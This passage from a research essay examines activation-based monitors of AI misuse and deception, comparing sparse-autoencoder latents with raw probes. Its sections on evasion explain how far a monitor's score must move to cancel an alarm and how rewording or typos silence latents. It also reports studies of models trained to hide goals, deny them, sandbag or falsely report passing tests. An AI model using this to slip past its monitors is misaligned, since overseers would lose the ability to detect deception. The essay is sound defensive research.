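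A latent that reappears in 60% of dictionaries has only about a 5% chance of passing the nine-of-ten rule. Training more dictionaries makes it even less likely to pass, because a larger vote better distinguishes it from more reliable latents.

The monitor loses more latents if the base selector must also pick the match. Suppose a latent reappears in 95% of dictionaries, and the selector picks it in 80% of those. It then has a 76% chance of being selected in each dictionary, and only a 27% chance of passing the nine-of-ten rule. Latents for rare kinds of misuse are especially likely to be lost this way, because a selector that can pick only 40 latents gains more accuracy from those for common kinds.

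The effect on coverage depends on how many latents respond to each kind of misuse. If three latents respond to one kind, each with a reappearance probability of 0.6, the chance that at least one passes the nine-of-ten rule is about 13%, assuming they pass or fail independently. With ten such latents, the chance is only 38%.

A six-of-ten rule would keep most of these latents. But out of 50 candidates that reappear only half the time, it would also let through about 19 on average, compared with 0.54 under the nine-of-ten rule. A better option is to run the base selector separately for each kind of misuse, so that rare kinds don't compete with common ones for places. The developer could then use a lenient rule only for kinds that would otherwise have no latent, and record that those latents may not reappear.

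If a latent fails the vote, the developer can also keep it by saving its encoder row and cut-off. If the SAE uses JumpReLU, the latent will work without the rest of its dictionary as long as the language model stays the same. The saved latent still provides its signal but has no link to newer dictionaries, so the developer would have to maintain it separately and retest it whenever the model changes.

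### Accuracy can hide a lost category

Overall accuracy may not show that a monitor no longer detects a whole kind of misuse. In this invented test of 10,000 conversations, one monitor uses all its candidate latents and the other uses only those that passed the vote.

| Conversations | Number | Handled correctly, all latents | Handled correctly, stable latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,000 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
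| Hacking | 600 | 540 | 546 |
| Fraud | 380 | 342 | 346 |
| Pathogens | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,810 | 9,812 |

The monitor with only stable latents misses every request about pathogens, yet its overall accuracy is slightly higher, at 98.12% against 98.10%. The share of misuse it catches falls only from 90.0% to 89.2%. Pathogen requests make up 2% of the misuse examples, so AUROC would fall by only 0.01 if the monitor went from ranking them above all harmless conversations to ranking them at random.

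The developer should report the detection rate for each kind of misuse, along with the number of test examples. A monitor that catches all five test examples of one kind could still have a true detection rate as low as 55% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). For the most serious kinds, the developer may need to write extra test cases, because ordinary traffic will contain too few.

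### Keeping a subspace instead of single latents

If different dictionaries learn different directions within the same small region, the developer could keep the region. Taeb, Shah and Chandrasekaran (2018), in *False Discovery and Its Control in Low-Rank Estimation*, extend stability selection to subspaces. Applied to one cluster of latents, their method would work as follows:

1. In each run, take the subspace spanned by the decoder directions of the cluster's selected latents.
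2. Compute the matrix P that projects any vector onto that subspace.
3. Average these matrices over all the runs.
4. Keep a subspace in which every direction u of length 1 has a score uᵀPu of at least α, where P is now the average matrix.

The score is the average squared cosine of the angle between u and each run's subspace. In the earlier example of two dictionaries that describe the same plane with different axes, every direction in the plane would score 1. The score also stays high when runs disagree slightly. If half the runs find one direction and half find another 40 degrees away, the direction midway between them scores 0.88.

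Taeb and colleagues prove a loose bound on how much of the kept subspace lies outside the true one. One of its terms is 2(1 − α) times the expected number of dimensions kept. If that number is ten and α is 0.9, this term alone is 2, so a fifth of the subspace could be wrong even when the bound holds.

A subspace is also harder to use than a latent. A latent is zero on most tokens, but the projection onto a subspace almost never is, so max-pooling over a long conversation may pick up noise. The monitor needs a small classifier to identify which directions within the subspace indicate misuse, and a reviewer can't look up what each axis means. These problems are manageable for a cluster that spans three or four dimensions, but not for all the unstable latents together, which span more than half of GPT-2's activation space.

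Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, use subspaces to score variables but still return individual ones. Their method measures the share of a variable's variation that the selected variables can explain in each run, then averages that share over the runs. If the four cover-up latents have pairwise correlations of 0.97 and every run selects one of them, each scores at least 0.95, instead of 0.25. The developer doesn't need to form clusters in advance. In a single synthetic example that they used to illustrate their own method, with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection kept no variables and had a test error of 17.38. Cluster stability selection kept 8 variables and had an error of 9.20, while the subspace method kept 12 and had an error of 0.32.

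Their method returns several sets of variables that work about equally well. A monitor's developer could use these sets to find which latents can replace one that disappears. The developer could also compare scores across dictionaries without matching decoder directions, because every dictionary encodes the same labelled conversations. But this needs many conversations, because with 40 selected latents and only 80 conversations, even unrelated latents would explain about half of the variation by chance.

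## Does relying on a few stable features make a monitor easier to evade?

A monitor that keeps only the latents that passed a vote may base each alarm on a few numbers. People can sometimes deliberately evade activation monitors, so the developer needs to know whether using few latents, or using stable ones, makes evasion easier. These two questions have different answers, and only the first has much evidence behind it.

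### How far the score has to move

Suppose a monitor averages k latents, and a conversation's score is above the alarm threshold by m. The score reaches the threshold if every latent falls by m. If the k values are treated as coordinates, the length of this joint change is

√(m² + … + m²) = m√k

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives m/‖w‖ as the length of the shortest change that moves a linear score by m, where w is the list of weights. In an average of k latents, every weight is 1/k, so ‖w‖ is 1/√k and the shortest change has length m√k. This is 2m with 4 latents and 10m with 100.

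Uneven weights make a monitor depend on fewer latents than it contains. In the payroll example, the weighted sum was 0.44 and the threshold of 0.55 corresponds to a sum of 0.20, so a fall of 0.24 would cancel the alarm. Because latent 51,903 has a weight of 1.5, it would only have to drop by 0.16, from 1.4 to 1.24, to cancel the alarm by itself. If all three latents had a weight of 0.8 and the margin were the same, a single latent would have to drop by 0.30.

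Adding latents helps only if the new ones separate deceptive conversations from honest ones about as well as the existing latents do. Otherwise the average margin m shrinks as k grows. The latents also have to fire. If a monitor has 100 latents but only four fire on a conversation, the alarm depends on those four.

Even then, m√k overstates the protection, because latents don't change independently. They all read the same activation vector, so one change to that vector can lower many of them at once. If all k latents fire, their encoder directions have length 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of ρ, the shortest change in activation space is

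m √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

| Latents averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0m | 1.8m | 1.6m | 1.3m |
| 20 | 4.5m | 2.6m | 2.0m | 1.4m |
| 100 | 10.0m | 3.0m | 2.2m | 1.4m |

At ρ = 0.2, the length never exceeds about 2.24m, no matter how many latents the monitor has. Copies of the same latent from several dictionaries have a ρ near 1, so they add almost nothing to the length.

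A raw-activation probe has thousands of weights, but together they form one direction, and the shortest change that evades the probe lies along it. Having more weights therefore doesn't by itself make the probe safer. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) relates the sparsity of linear models to their robustness, but finds no such relation when the change is measured by Euclidean length. People also have to evade a monitor by writing text, not by editing activations directly, and many small changes in activation space may not correspond to any sensible text. The geometry is useful for comparing monitors, but not for predicting how often one will fail.

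### What spam and malware filters showed

Security researchers studied the same problem in spam filters, where the features are words and the sender chooses them. Globerson and Roweis (2006) designed classifiers to perform as well as possible when the most damaging features are deleted. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading weight more evenly across features. In one version, they trained several linear classifiers on random subsets of the features and averaged the weights. Some subsets lack a very informative word, so the classifiers trained on them rely more on other words.

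Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, tested random feature subsets and ordinary bagging on a public collection of emails. They trained classifiers on 20,000 emails, then altered the features of spam among the next 20,000. They scored the evenness of the weights from 0, when one feature has all the weight, to 1, when all weights are equal. With words as features, bagging raised the evenness of a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, from 0.23 to as much as 0.27 and always made it more robust. Random feature subsets sometimes raised evenness slightly, but they helped that SVM only against a simulated spammer who changed words in random order, not against one who knew the weights.

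The results reversed for SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that combines hundreds of yes-or-no tests. Its developers adjust the weights by hand, partly because they don't trust learned weights. The hand-adjusted weights had an evenness of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for an SVM. Random subsets raised the SVM's evenness to as much as 0.43 and made it about as robust as the hand-adjusted filter when many features changed. Bagging barely helped, probably because a few tests were so informative that every classifier relied on them.

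Evenness is an unreliable guide, though. Zhang and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between evenness and the number of features that had to change before a classifier failed. They suggest this is because evenness ignores how often each feature occurs.

Their main subject was feature selection. Earlier work had found that removing features could leave accuracy intact while making a classifier easier to evade. They therefore chose features to maximise

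G + λS

where G is ordinary accuracy, S is the average number of changes needed to defeat the classifier, and λ sets the balance. They compared this with ordinary selection on 500 candidate words. Without an attack, the two methods performed about equally well. Under attack, their method always detected significantly more spam at a 1% false-alarm rate. In a second test, on malware in PDF files, it usually did better, but the results varied more. The method has to simulate attacks for every set of features it considers, which makes it expensive. They also raise the question that matters for stability selection, whether features that persist under random changes to the data are also harder to evade, and leave it open.

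*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest numbers, from a detector of Android malware with 10,000 features. The researchers capped the size of each weight. When the attacker knew everything about the classifier, changing two features cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%. With capped weights, the same drop required changing fifteen. The cap only slightly lowered detection of unmodified malware. A version restricted to features that an attacker couldn't remove did significantly worse on unmodified malware, so hard-to-change features can be less informative.

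Sparse weights can make a linear classifier easier or harder to evade, depending on how an attacker changes the input. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), Demontis, Russu and colleagues use results from robust optimisation to show that capping the largest weight is best against large changes to a few features, while an L1 penalty, which produces sparse weights, is best against tiny changes to all of them. They combine the two in a penalty that gives up some robustness for fewer features, and it worked reasonably well on spam and PDF malware.

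These studies support limiting a monitor's dependence on any one latent, but their numbers don't apply to latents. A spammer can delete a word directly, but a latent responds to the whole context, so a change of wording may alter many latents or none.

### When ordinary rewording silences a latent

A latent can also fail to activate when nobody is trying to avoid the monitor, because a user or a model expresses the same thing differently. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten passages similar to those that activate a latent, then counted how many activated it. They examined 1,347 latents with very accurate descriptions, from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly matched passages didn't cause these failures, since people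 judged 79% of the passages that failed to be indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for real examples themselves.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated which latents stop being active when a text is reworded, and why. They had GPT-4o reword short texts, checked that the meaning hadn't changed, and compared the active latents before and after. In a TopK dictionary for GPT-2 with 12,288 latents and a limit of 128 active ones, common latents stayed active 96% of the time. Rare latents, defined as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, stayed active only 58% of the time.

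The cause is the TopK cut-off. Rewording a sentence changes every latent's value slightly, so a latent that barely made the top 128 can fall below the cut-off. One rare latent ranked 128th on a sentence about the band BIGBANG and 155th on the reworded version. Among active latents sorted by distance from the cut-off, 94.1% of the nearest eighth dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the farthest eighth.

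Dictionary size made little difference, but the number of active latents mattered a lot. Raising the limit on active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, because more values were close to the cut-off. The higher limit also improved reconstruction, so a developer who looks only at reconstruction could choose the less reliable setting.

Replacing TopK with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own fixed cut-off instead of keeping only the k highest, doesn't stop latents near the cut-off from dropping out after rewording. In a public JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 61.8% of the active latents nearest their cut-offs dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the farthest.

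Huang and colleagues tried to make latents respond more reliably to reworded text by adding a training loss. For each latent that is active on the original text, the loss penalises the SAE if, on the reworded text, that latent doesn't score higher than the eight latents just below the cut-off. On texts they had not used for tuning, the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with less than a 1% increase in reconstruction error. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 93%, and sensitivity fell slightly on Gemma 2 9B.

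Some of the GPT-2 gain may also come from latents firing more readily on any text. In a separate check, the repair raised the share of rare latents that stayed active on a true rewording from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share that fired on a rewording of unrelated text from 45.2% to 50.7%. A monitor using such latents might catch more reworded deception but also raise more false alarms.

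The dropout rates don't apply directly to a monitor. For the rewording test, Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activations before encoding them, whereas a monitor that encodes every token and max-pools the results gives a latent many chances to fire. They also excluded latents that fired on less than 0.5% of activation vectors, which were about three-quarters of all latents that ever fired. Latents for rare kinds of misuse would probably have been excluded.

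*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos can also break raw-activation probes, even though the model still interprets the request correctly. A typo greatly changes the activations at the affected token, but the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. A monitor that depends on one token is therefore more vulnerable to typos than one that combines evidence from many.

No one seems to have measured whether stable latents withstand rewording better than unstable ones. Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between a latent's sensitivity and its similarity to its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, while Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions are more likely to reappear. The two papers measure crowding differently, but their results suggest that a latent can reappear in every dictionary and still be sensitive to wording.

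### Predictable, but perhaps harder to change

A latent that reappears in most of a developer's dictionaries will probably appear in other people's too, so anyone with the model's weights could train an SAE and find many of the latents a monitor uses. This is a concern mainly for models with public weights, because outsiders can't read a model's activations through an API.

Spam filters can be much harder to evade when the attacker knows less about them. Biggio and colleagues measured how many words a simulated spammer had to change to lower a logistic regression's performance score from 0.099 to 0.08, out of a maximum of 0.1. The spammer had to change fewer than 20 words when it knew the weights, more than 60 when the ranking of the words was partly scrambled, and more than 400 when the ranking was random. Keeping only the exact weights secret may not be enough, because in spam tests by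 Zhang and colleagues, an approximate copy of the classifier was almost as useful to the attacker as the real one, as long as the attacker knew the selected features.

An outsider who found the same directions would still have to work out which of thousands the monitor uses. Matching directions may also affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested whether removing either latent in a matched pair had the same effect on the output of DINOv2, a vision model. A smaller share of pairs passed at layer 6 than at layer 11. A developer who chose unstable latents to make them harder for outsiders to find would lose them at the next retraining. A raw-activation probe is no better hidden, because anyone with the model and similar labelled examples can fit a similar one.

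However, the masking experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that stable latents may be harder to suppress without interfering with the model's task. A stable latent for something the model needs for its task might stay active as long as the model performs that task, whereas an unstable latent for a particular word fragment stops activating when the wording changes.

Researchers have tested whether latents reappear and how much switching them off damages the model, but not whether either property affects evasion. An outsider using a different training recipe or different data would probably recover fewer latents than the reappearance tests suggest. The masking experiments switched off many latents at once, so switching off a single latent for covering up a failure might still do the model almost no damage. Until someone compares how monitors built on stable and unstable latents perform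 under attack, developers shouldn't count stability as a weakness or a defence.

### Defences

After the vote, the developer can refit the monitor with a limit on each weight, so that the classifier doesn't discard half of the surviving latents or depend too heavily on one. The developer can then test the monitor by setting each latent to zero in turn and counting the lost alarms. If zeroing one latent loses 30% of the detections for some kind of misuse, the monitor needs more latents for that kind. Near-duplicates should be zeroed together, since the same change in wording is likely to deactivate them all.

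Running several monitors can also help if they fail on different conversations. Two monitors that each miss 10% of deceptive conversations will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Monitors built on two dictionaries trained on the same layer are likely to make similar errors, because the dictionaries share many stable latents. It might be better to combine a latent monitor, a raw-activation probe like those that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, and a language model that reads the text. Biggio and colleagues warn that an attacker may not have to defeat every part of a combined system, citing evidence that faking one biometric trait can be enough to fool a system that checks several. Averaging the monitors' scores can let one confident wrong score cancel a correct alarm, while raising an alarm whenever either of two monitors fires can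 double the false-alarm rate.

Testing a monitor on reworded conversations shows, before deployment, whether ordinary changes in wording break it. The developer should write several versions of each test conversation, check that the label still applies, and report how often the monitor catches every version as well as the average. For deception, the label check has to be strict because a small rewording can change whether a statement is clearly false. After a crash, "All 214 tests passed" is clearly false in a way that "the tests look fine so far" is not. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) recommends separately examining cases where rewording changes the model's own behaviour, because every predictor it tested did worse on them.

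Varied training examples make a monitor less sensitive to wording. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), rewording lowered one monitor's performance by 0.08 when it had 100 training examples per class, but by only 0.02 when it had 2,000. Even with more data, some other changes in how a request was framed still caused large losses.

A developer who uses stability selection can also have each of the 20 retrained dictionaries encode its own independently reworded copy of the labelled conversations. The base selector would choose latents using that copy, so a latent would need to be selected consistently across changes in wording as well as retraining to get 18 votes. The binomial calculation would still apply, because the runs would remain independent given the original conversations.

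## Do monitors built on stable features detect better than probes on raw activations?

A developer can avoid nearly all the work described so far by using a raw-activation probe, because it doesn't depend on a dictionary that might be retrained. A linear probe is also fairly stable. With the usual L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, its loss is strictly convex, so training on the same data gives the same weights from any starting point. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that linear probes trained with different seeds pointed in very similar directions.

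The developer of an SAE monitor can partly answer this objection by saving the encoder rows and cut-offs of the chosen latents. But those rows are another small classifier on raw activations, and finding them took 21 dictionaries. Changing the language model can break either kind of monitor, but it doesn't always. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a probe can carry over from a base model to a distilled one. Latents are therefore worth the extra work only if they detect more, need fewer labels, transfer better to new situations, or are easier to check and correct.

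### What latents could add

An SAE computes its latents from the same activations that a raw probe reads, so it can't add information. It can only make the information easier to use. Suppose a monitor reads one token and uses its latents without their cut-offs. Latent i then has the value eᵢ · x + bᵢ, where eᵢ is its encoder row, and the monitor's score is

Σ wᵢ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ) = (Σ wᵢeᵢ) · x + Σ wᵢbᵢ

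The right-hand side is a linear probe on the raw activations x, with weights Σ wᵢeᵢ. The SAE monitor is therefore a raw probe that can only use combinations of the chosen directions. This restriction may help when labels are scarce, because it leaves fewer weights to fit. With plenty of labels, an unrestricted probe should do at least as well.

This equivalence no longer holds when a monitor uses cut-offs or pooling. Max-pooling takes each latent's highest value across tokens before the monitor combines the latents, which no linear probe on a single token can do. So when an SAE monitor beats a raw probe, the advantage may come from the pooling rather than the dictionary.

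### The comparisons of 2025

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest test, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B. They tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes would help a practitioner who already has five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, then applies it to separate test data. SAE probes did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance.

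They expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. When the test data differed from the training data, for example because the text was in another language, logistic regression on raw activations usually did better.

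The main experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. Tillman and Mossing pooled over all tokens and got a result more favourable to dictionary latents. They trained a dictionary of 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and tested it on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of movie reviews. Max-pooled latents generally beat a probe on the last token's raw activations when there were enough labels. Sentiment was an exception when labels were few, probably because the last token holds most of the signal.

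However, Tillman and Mossing found that a simpler method worked at least as well as the SAE monitor. They appended a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and trained a raw probe on the last token after it. This prompted probe needed fewer labels than the SAE monitor and matched it when labels were plentiful. It also transferred better to other languages and to another conversation format. SAE latents did worse than an ordinary raw probe in two of the four transfer tests, while prompted probes matched or beat the ordinary probe in all four. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probes if the developer can run the model on the extra text, and SAE probes if not.

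Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also report that SAE latents beat raw activations at detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. But they summed the latents over every token and gave the raw probe only the last token's activations, so the advantage could come from the SAE's dictionary, from reading more of the text, or from both.

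Heindrich and colleagues looked at transfer more closely, using a model's ability to recognise whether it can answer a question. The best single latents they found using passages from one reading-comprehension dataset reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on that dataset, compared with 0.9 for a probe on raw activations. Both were erratic on other datasets. Some latents did well on questions about celebrities, where the raw probe did badly, but the latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions.

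The dictionary contained good latents for several of the other datasets, but the search on the original data had not picked them. The vote in stability selection can only keep latents that the base selector finds with the labels it has, so adding twenty more dictionaries would not help if the labelled examples all come from one kind of situation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of concepts that appeared in training, and proposes replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each input.

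### Raw probes for misuse catch up on pooling

Raw probes can also pool well, but they need to score each token along a learned direction first and then pool the scores. Tillman and Mossing tried taking the maximum of each raw activation number instead, which didn't help, probably because a single activation number has no clear meaning. They also found that max-pooled latents worked about equally well with and without their cut-offs.

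Kramár and colleagues' preferred misuse probe for Gemini takes a weighted average of token scores within each ten-token window and keeps the highest result. Averaging over the whole prompt fails on long inputs because harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose 50 consecutive tokens of a 10,000-token prompt score 6 and the rest score −2. The overall average is −1.96, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, but the windowed probe would score the prompt at 6.

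For the long-context test, they hid short requests for help with cyberattacks in large amounts of code.

| Monitor | Long-context attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
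| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The highest-window probe was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts gave similar results but used 22 times the resources.

Even with better pooling, the highest-window probe missed a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns and more than 40% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the conversation caught more of both but cost far more. The best arrangement used the probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to the language model. It made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Google has deployed probes informed by this work.

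These probes are not linear, so retraining does change them. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. For a typical design, choosing that seed over a middling one lowered the test error by only 0.003, whereas moving from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. Seed variation is therefore a small problem for a raw probe, and it is easy to deal with because training another probe doesn't require another dictionary.

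Kramár and colleagues did not test SAE latents. The advantage reported for SAEs in 2025 was over probes that read only the last token, and it may disappear against probes that pool information across tokens as effectively as Kramár's.

### Raw probes for deception

In the most direct comparison on deception, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026, *Beyond Liars' Bench*) trained the same types of probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B and on latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary, and the two sets of probes performed similarly.

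Probes on raw activations have produced the strongest results for deception. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. To avoid some of the labelling problems that Smith and colleagues describe, they looked only for statements that contradict something clearly established earlier in the conversation. The payroll assistant's claim that all 214 tests passed would qualify, because the log shows a crash. Most of the examples are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply.

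The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing long tasks with software tools. Some agents had secret instructions to also do something harmful. After each step, the researchers appended a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. They supplied the answer "Yes" and then "No", and used the difference between the probe's two scores. This is close to the prompted probing that Tillman and Mossing recommended.

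The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of hidden harmful tasks, and 0.980 on BashArena, where agents administer computer systems. The best language-model monitors that read the agents' actions, but not their private reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, the share of steps flagged after the harmful task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher with the best probe than with a monitor using Kimi K3, another large open-weight model. Simple linear probes came close to the more complex designs on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.98 for the more complex designs.

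A harder test used lies that nobody could identify from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues took eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, and compared false denials with true ones. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that had learned to answer maths questions wrongly in English. For that model, the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of it doing so. But a simple baseline, which compared how likely the model was to admit or deny the lie, had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, about the same as the probe's 0.908.

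One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions said the user was a business customer. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in conversations with free users. If so, no activation monitor would catch those denials, whether it used raw activations or dictionary features.

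It is also unclear how much information activations add beyond the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original conversation, and others used activations from running the same text through the same model again in a different format or with a different system prompt. The original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. Paraphrasing the text first lowered AUROC by more. For the largest Gemma model, it fell from 0.97 to 0.87 on the hint task.

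This suggests an untested way to avoid retraining. A company could permanently keep one old model and its dictionary and run them on newer models' conversations, so the latents would never change. This would require extra compute for each conversation, and it would miss any lie that is detectable only in the newer model's activations.

### Learning from a few examples

If real deception is rare, a monitor that learns from a handful of examples would be valuable even if a probe on raw activations does better with 163,016 examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several types of probe, including one on SAE latents, on one to ten positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had many more negative examples, 1,750 for spam detection and 340 for an honesty test. The extra negatives raised the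 AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Adding one example written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty for each made the probes worse.

Negative examples should matter even more when a developer chooses latents, because an irrelevant latent can separate a small set of examples by chance. With five deceptive and five honest conversations, an irrelevant latent has a 1 in 252 chance of giving all the deceptive ones higher values, so about 260 of 65,536 irrelevant latents would separate the examples perfectly. With 1,000 honest conversations instead of five, the chance falls to about 1 in 8 trillion. These figures assume independent conversations and no ties, but ties are common because real latents are often zero. Honest conversations are plentiful, so a developer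 who has few deceptive examples can still limit chance separation when choosing latents, but confounded labels remain a problem.

This does not give SAE monitors an advantage in data efficiency. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from SAEs at any training-set size, and Tillman and Mossing found that prompted probes on raw activations did best with few labels.

### A stable latent can still be narrow

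Deception may not have a single representation in a model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B by pairing true facts with honest and deceptive system prompts. They wrote a separate pair of prompts for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. A probe trained with a generic prompt pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe had 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this is an upper limit because they used the test results to choose.

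Moustafa and colleagues found even larger differences between kinds of lie. They trained a logistic regression on general examples of lying, using activations from about two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1. They compared it with a probe trained on half of each test dataset.

| What the model lies about | General training examples | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, after instructions to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
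| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The comparison isn't quite equal, because the probes in the last column read the model's activations after a follow-up question. Still, the activations contain a signal for each kind of lie, and the general probe uses the wrong direction. A score of 0.13 means it usually rates the honest answer as more deceptive.

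An SAE latent can therefore be stable across dictionaries but detect only some kinds of deception. Like the latent for the word "secret" in the earlier example, it could win every vote and still miss the payroll assistant's report, because the vote varies only the dictionary and not the kind of deception. A raw probe trained on the same labels would have the same weakness, so this is a reason to collect broader labels for either monitor. Developers could also use a separate monitor for each kind of deception, but 16 monitors sharing a 1% false-alarm budget would get only about 0.06% each.

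Natarajan and colleagues found that probes for six kinds of deception, including evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave highly correlated scores (0.85 on average). When they generated new test data for each kind, the matching probe beat the generic probe in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight.

Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this work as a reason to train on varied data, but their own experiment only modestly supports this. With the number of training examples held fixed, using more of the 28 sources clearly improved detection on SHADE-Arena in 16 of 108 comparisons. Adding more examples helped much more consistently. Perhaps asking the same follow-up question after every conversation brings different lies into a common form, so that one probe can detect more kinds of them, but nobody has tested this explanation.

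### Can people read and correct the latents?

The best remaining argument for selected latents is that a reviewer who reads their descriptions can notice one that tracks something irrelevant and remove it. This is practical only if the list is short, but ten latents were enough for Tillman and Mossing to get competitive results on harassment when they had plenty of labels. In the concealment study described earlier, reading the latents revealed that one fired on stock phrases, which p-values alone would not have shown.

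Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether pruning less relevant latents improves SAE probes, using three tasks on which the probes had transferred badly. One language model described the eight latents in each probe, and another ranked them by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. For a task about spotting the phrase "living room", it ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top latent raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. For the third task, they conclude that the probe needed all eight latents, although their text describes the change of 0.077 after pruning as an increase.

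They also found that simpler methods without an SAE could reveal many of the same problems, such as spurious correlations and mislabelled data. A developer can read the conversations that a raw probe scores highest and look for what they have in common. If the probe relies on an unwanted direction, given by a unit vector u, the developer can remove that direction from the probe's weights w by replacing them with w − (w · u)u, or can add training examples that break the correlation.

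*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides the best evidence that interpreting directions helps detect deception, without using a dictionary. Yoo and Skapars trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios. They computed the 100 principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. For each component, a language model read the training examples with the highest and lowest values, described the contrast between them, and rated how well that contrast would apply elsewhere. They then trained a new probe on the 19 components with the best ratings.

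| Test data | All activations | 19 chosen components | Components chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

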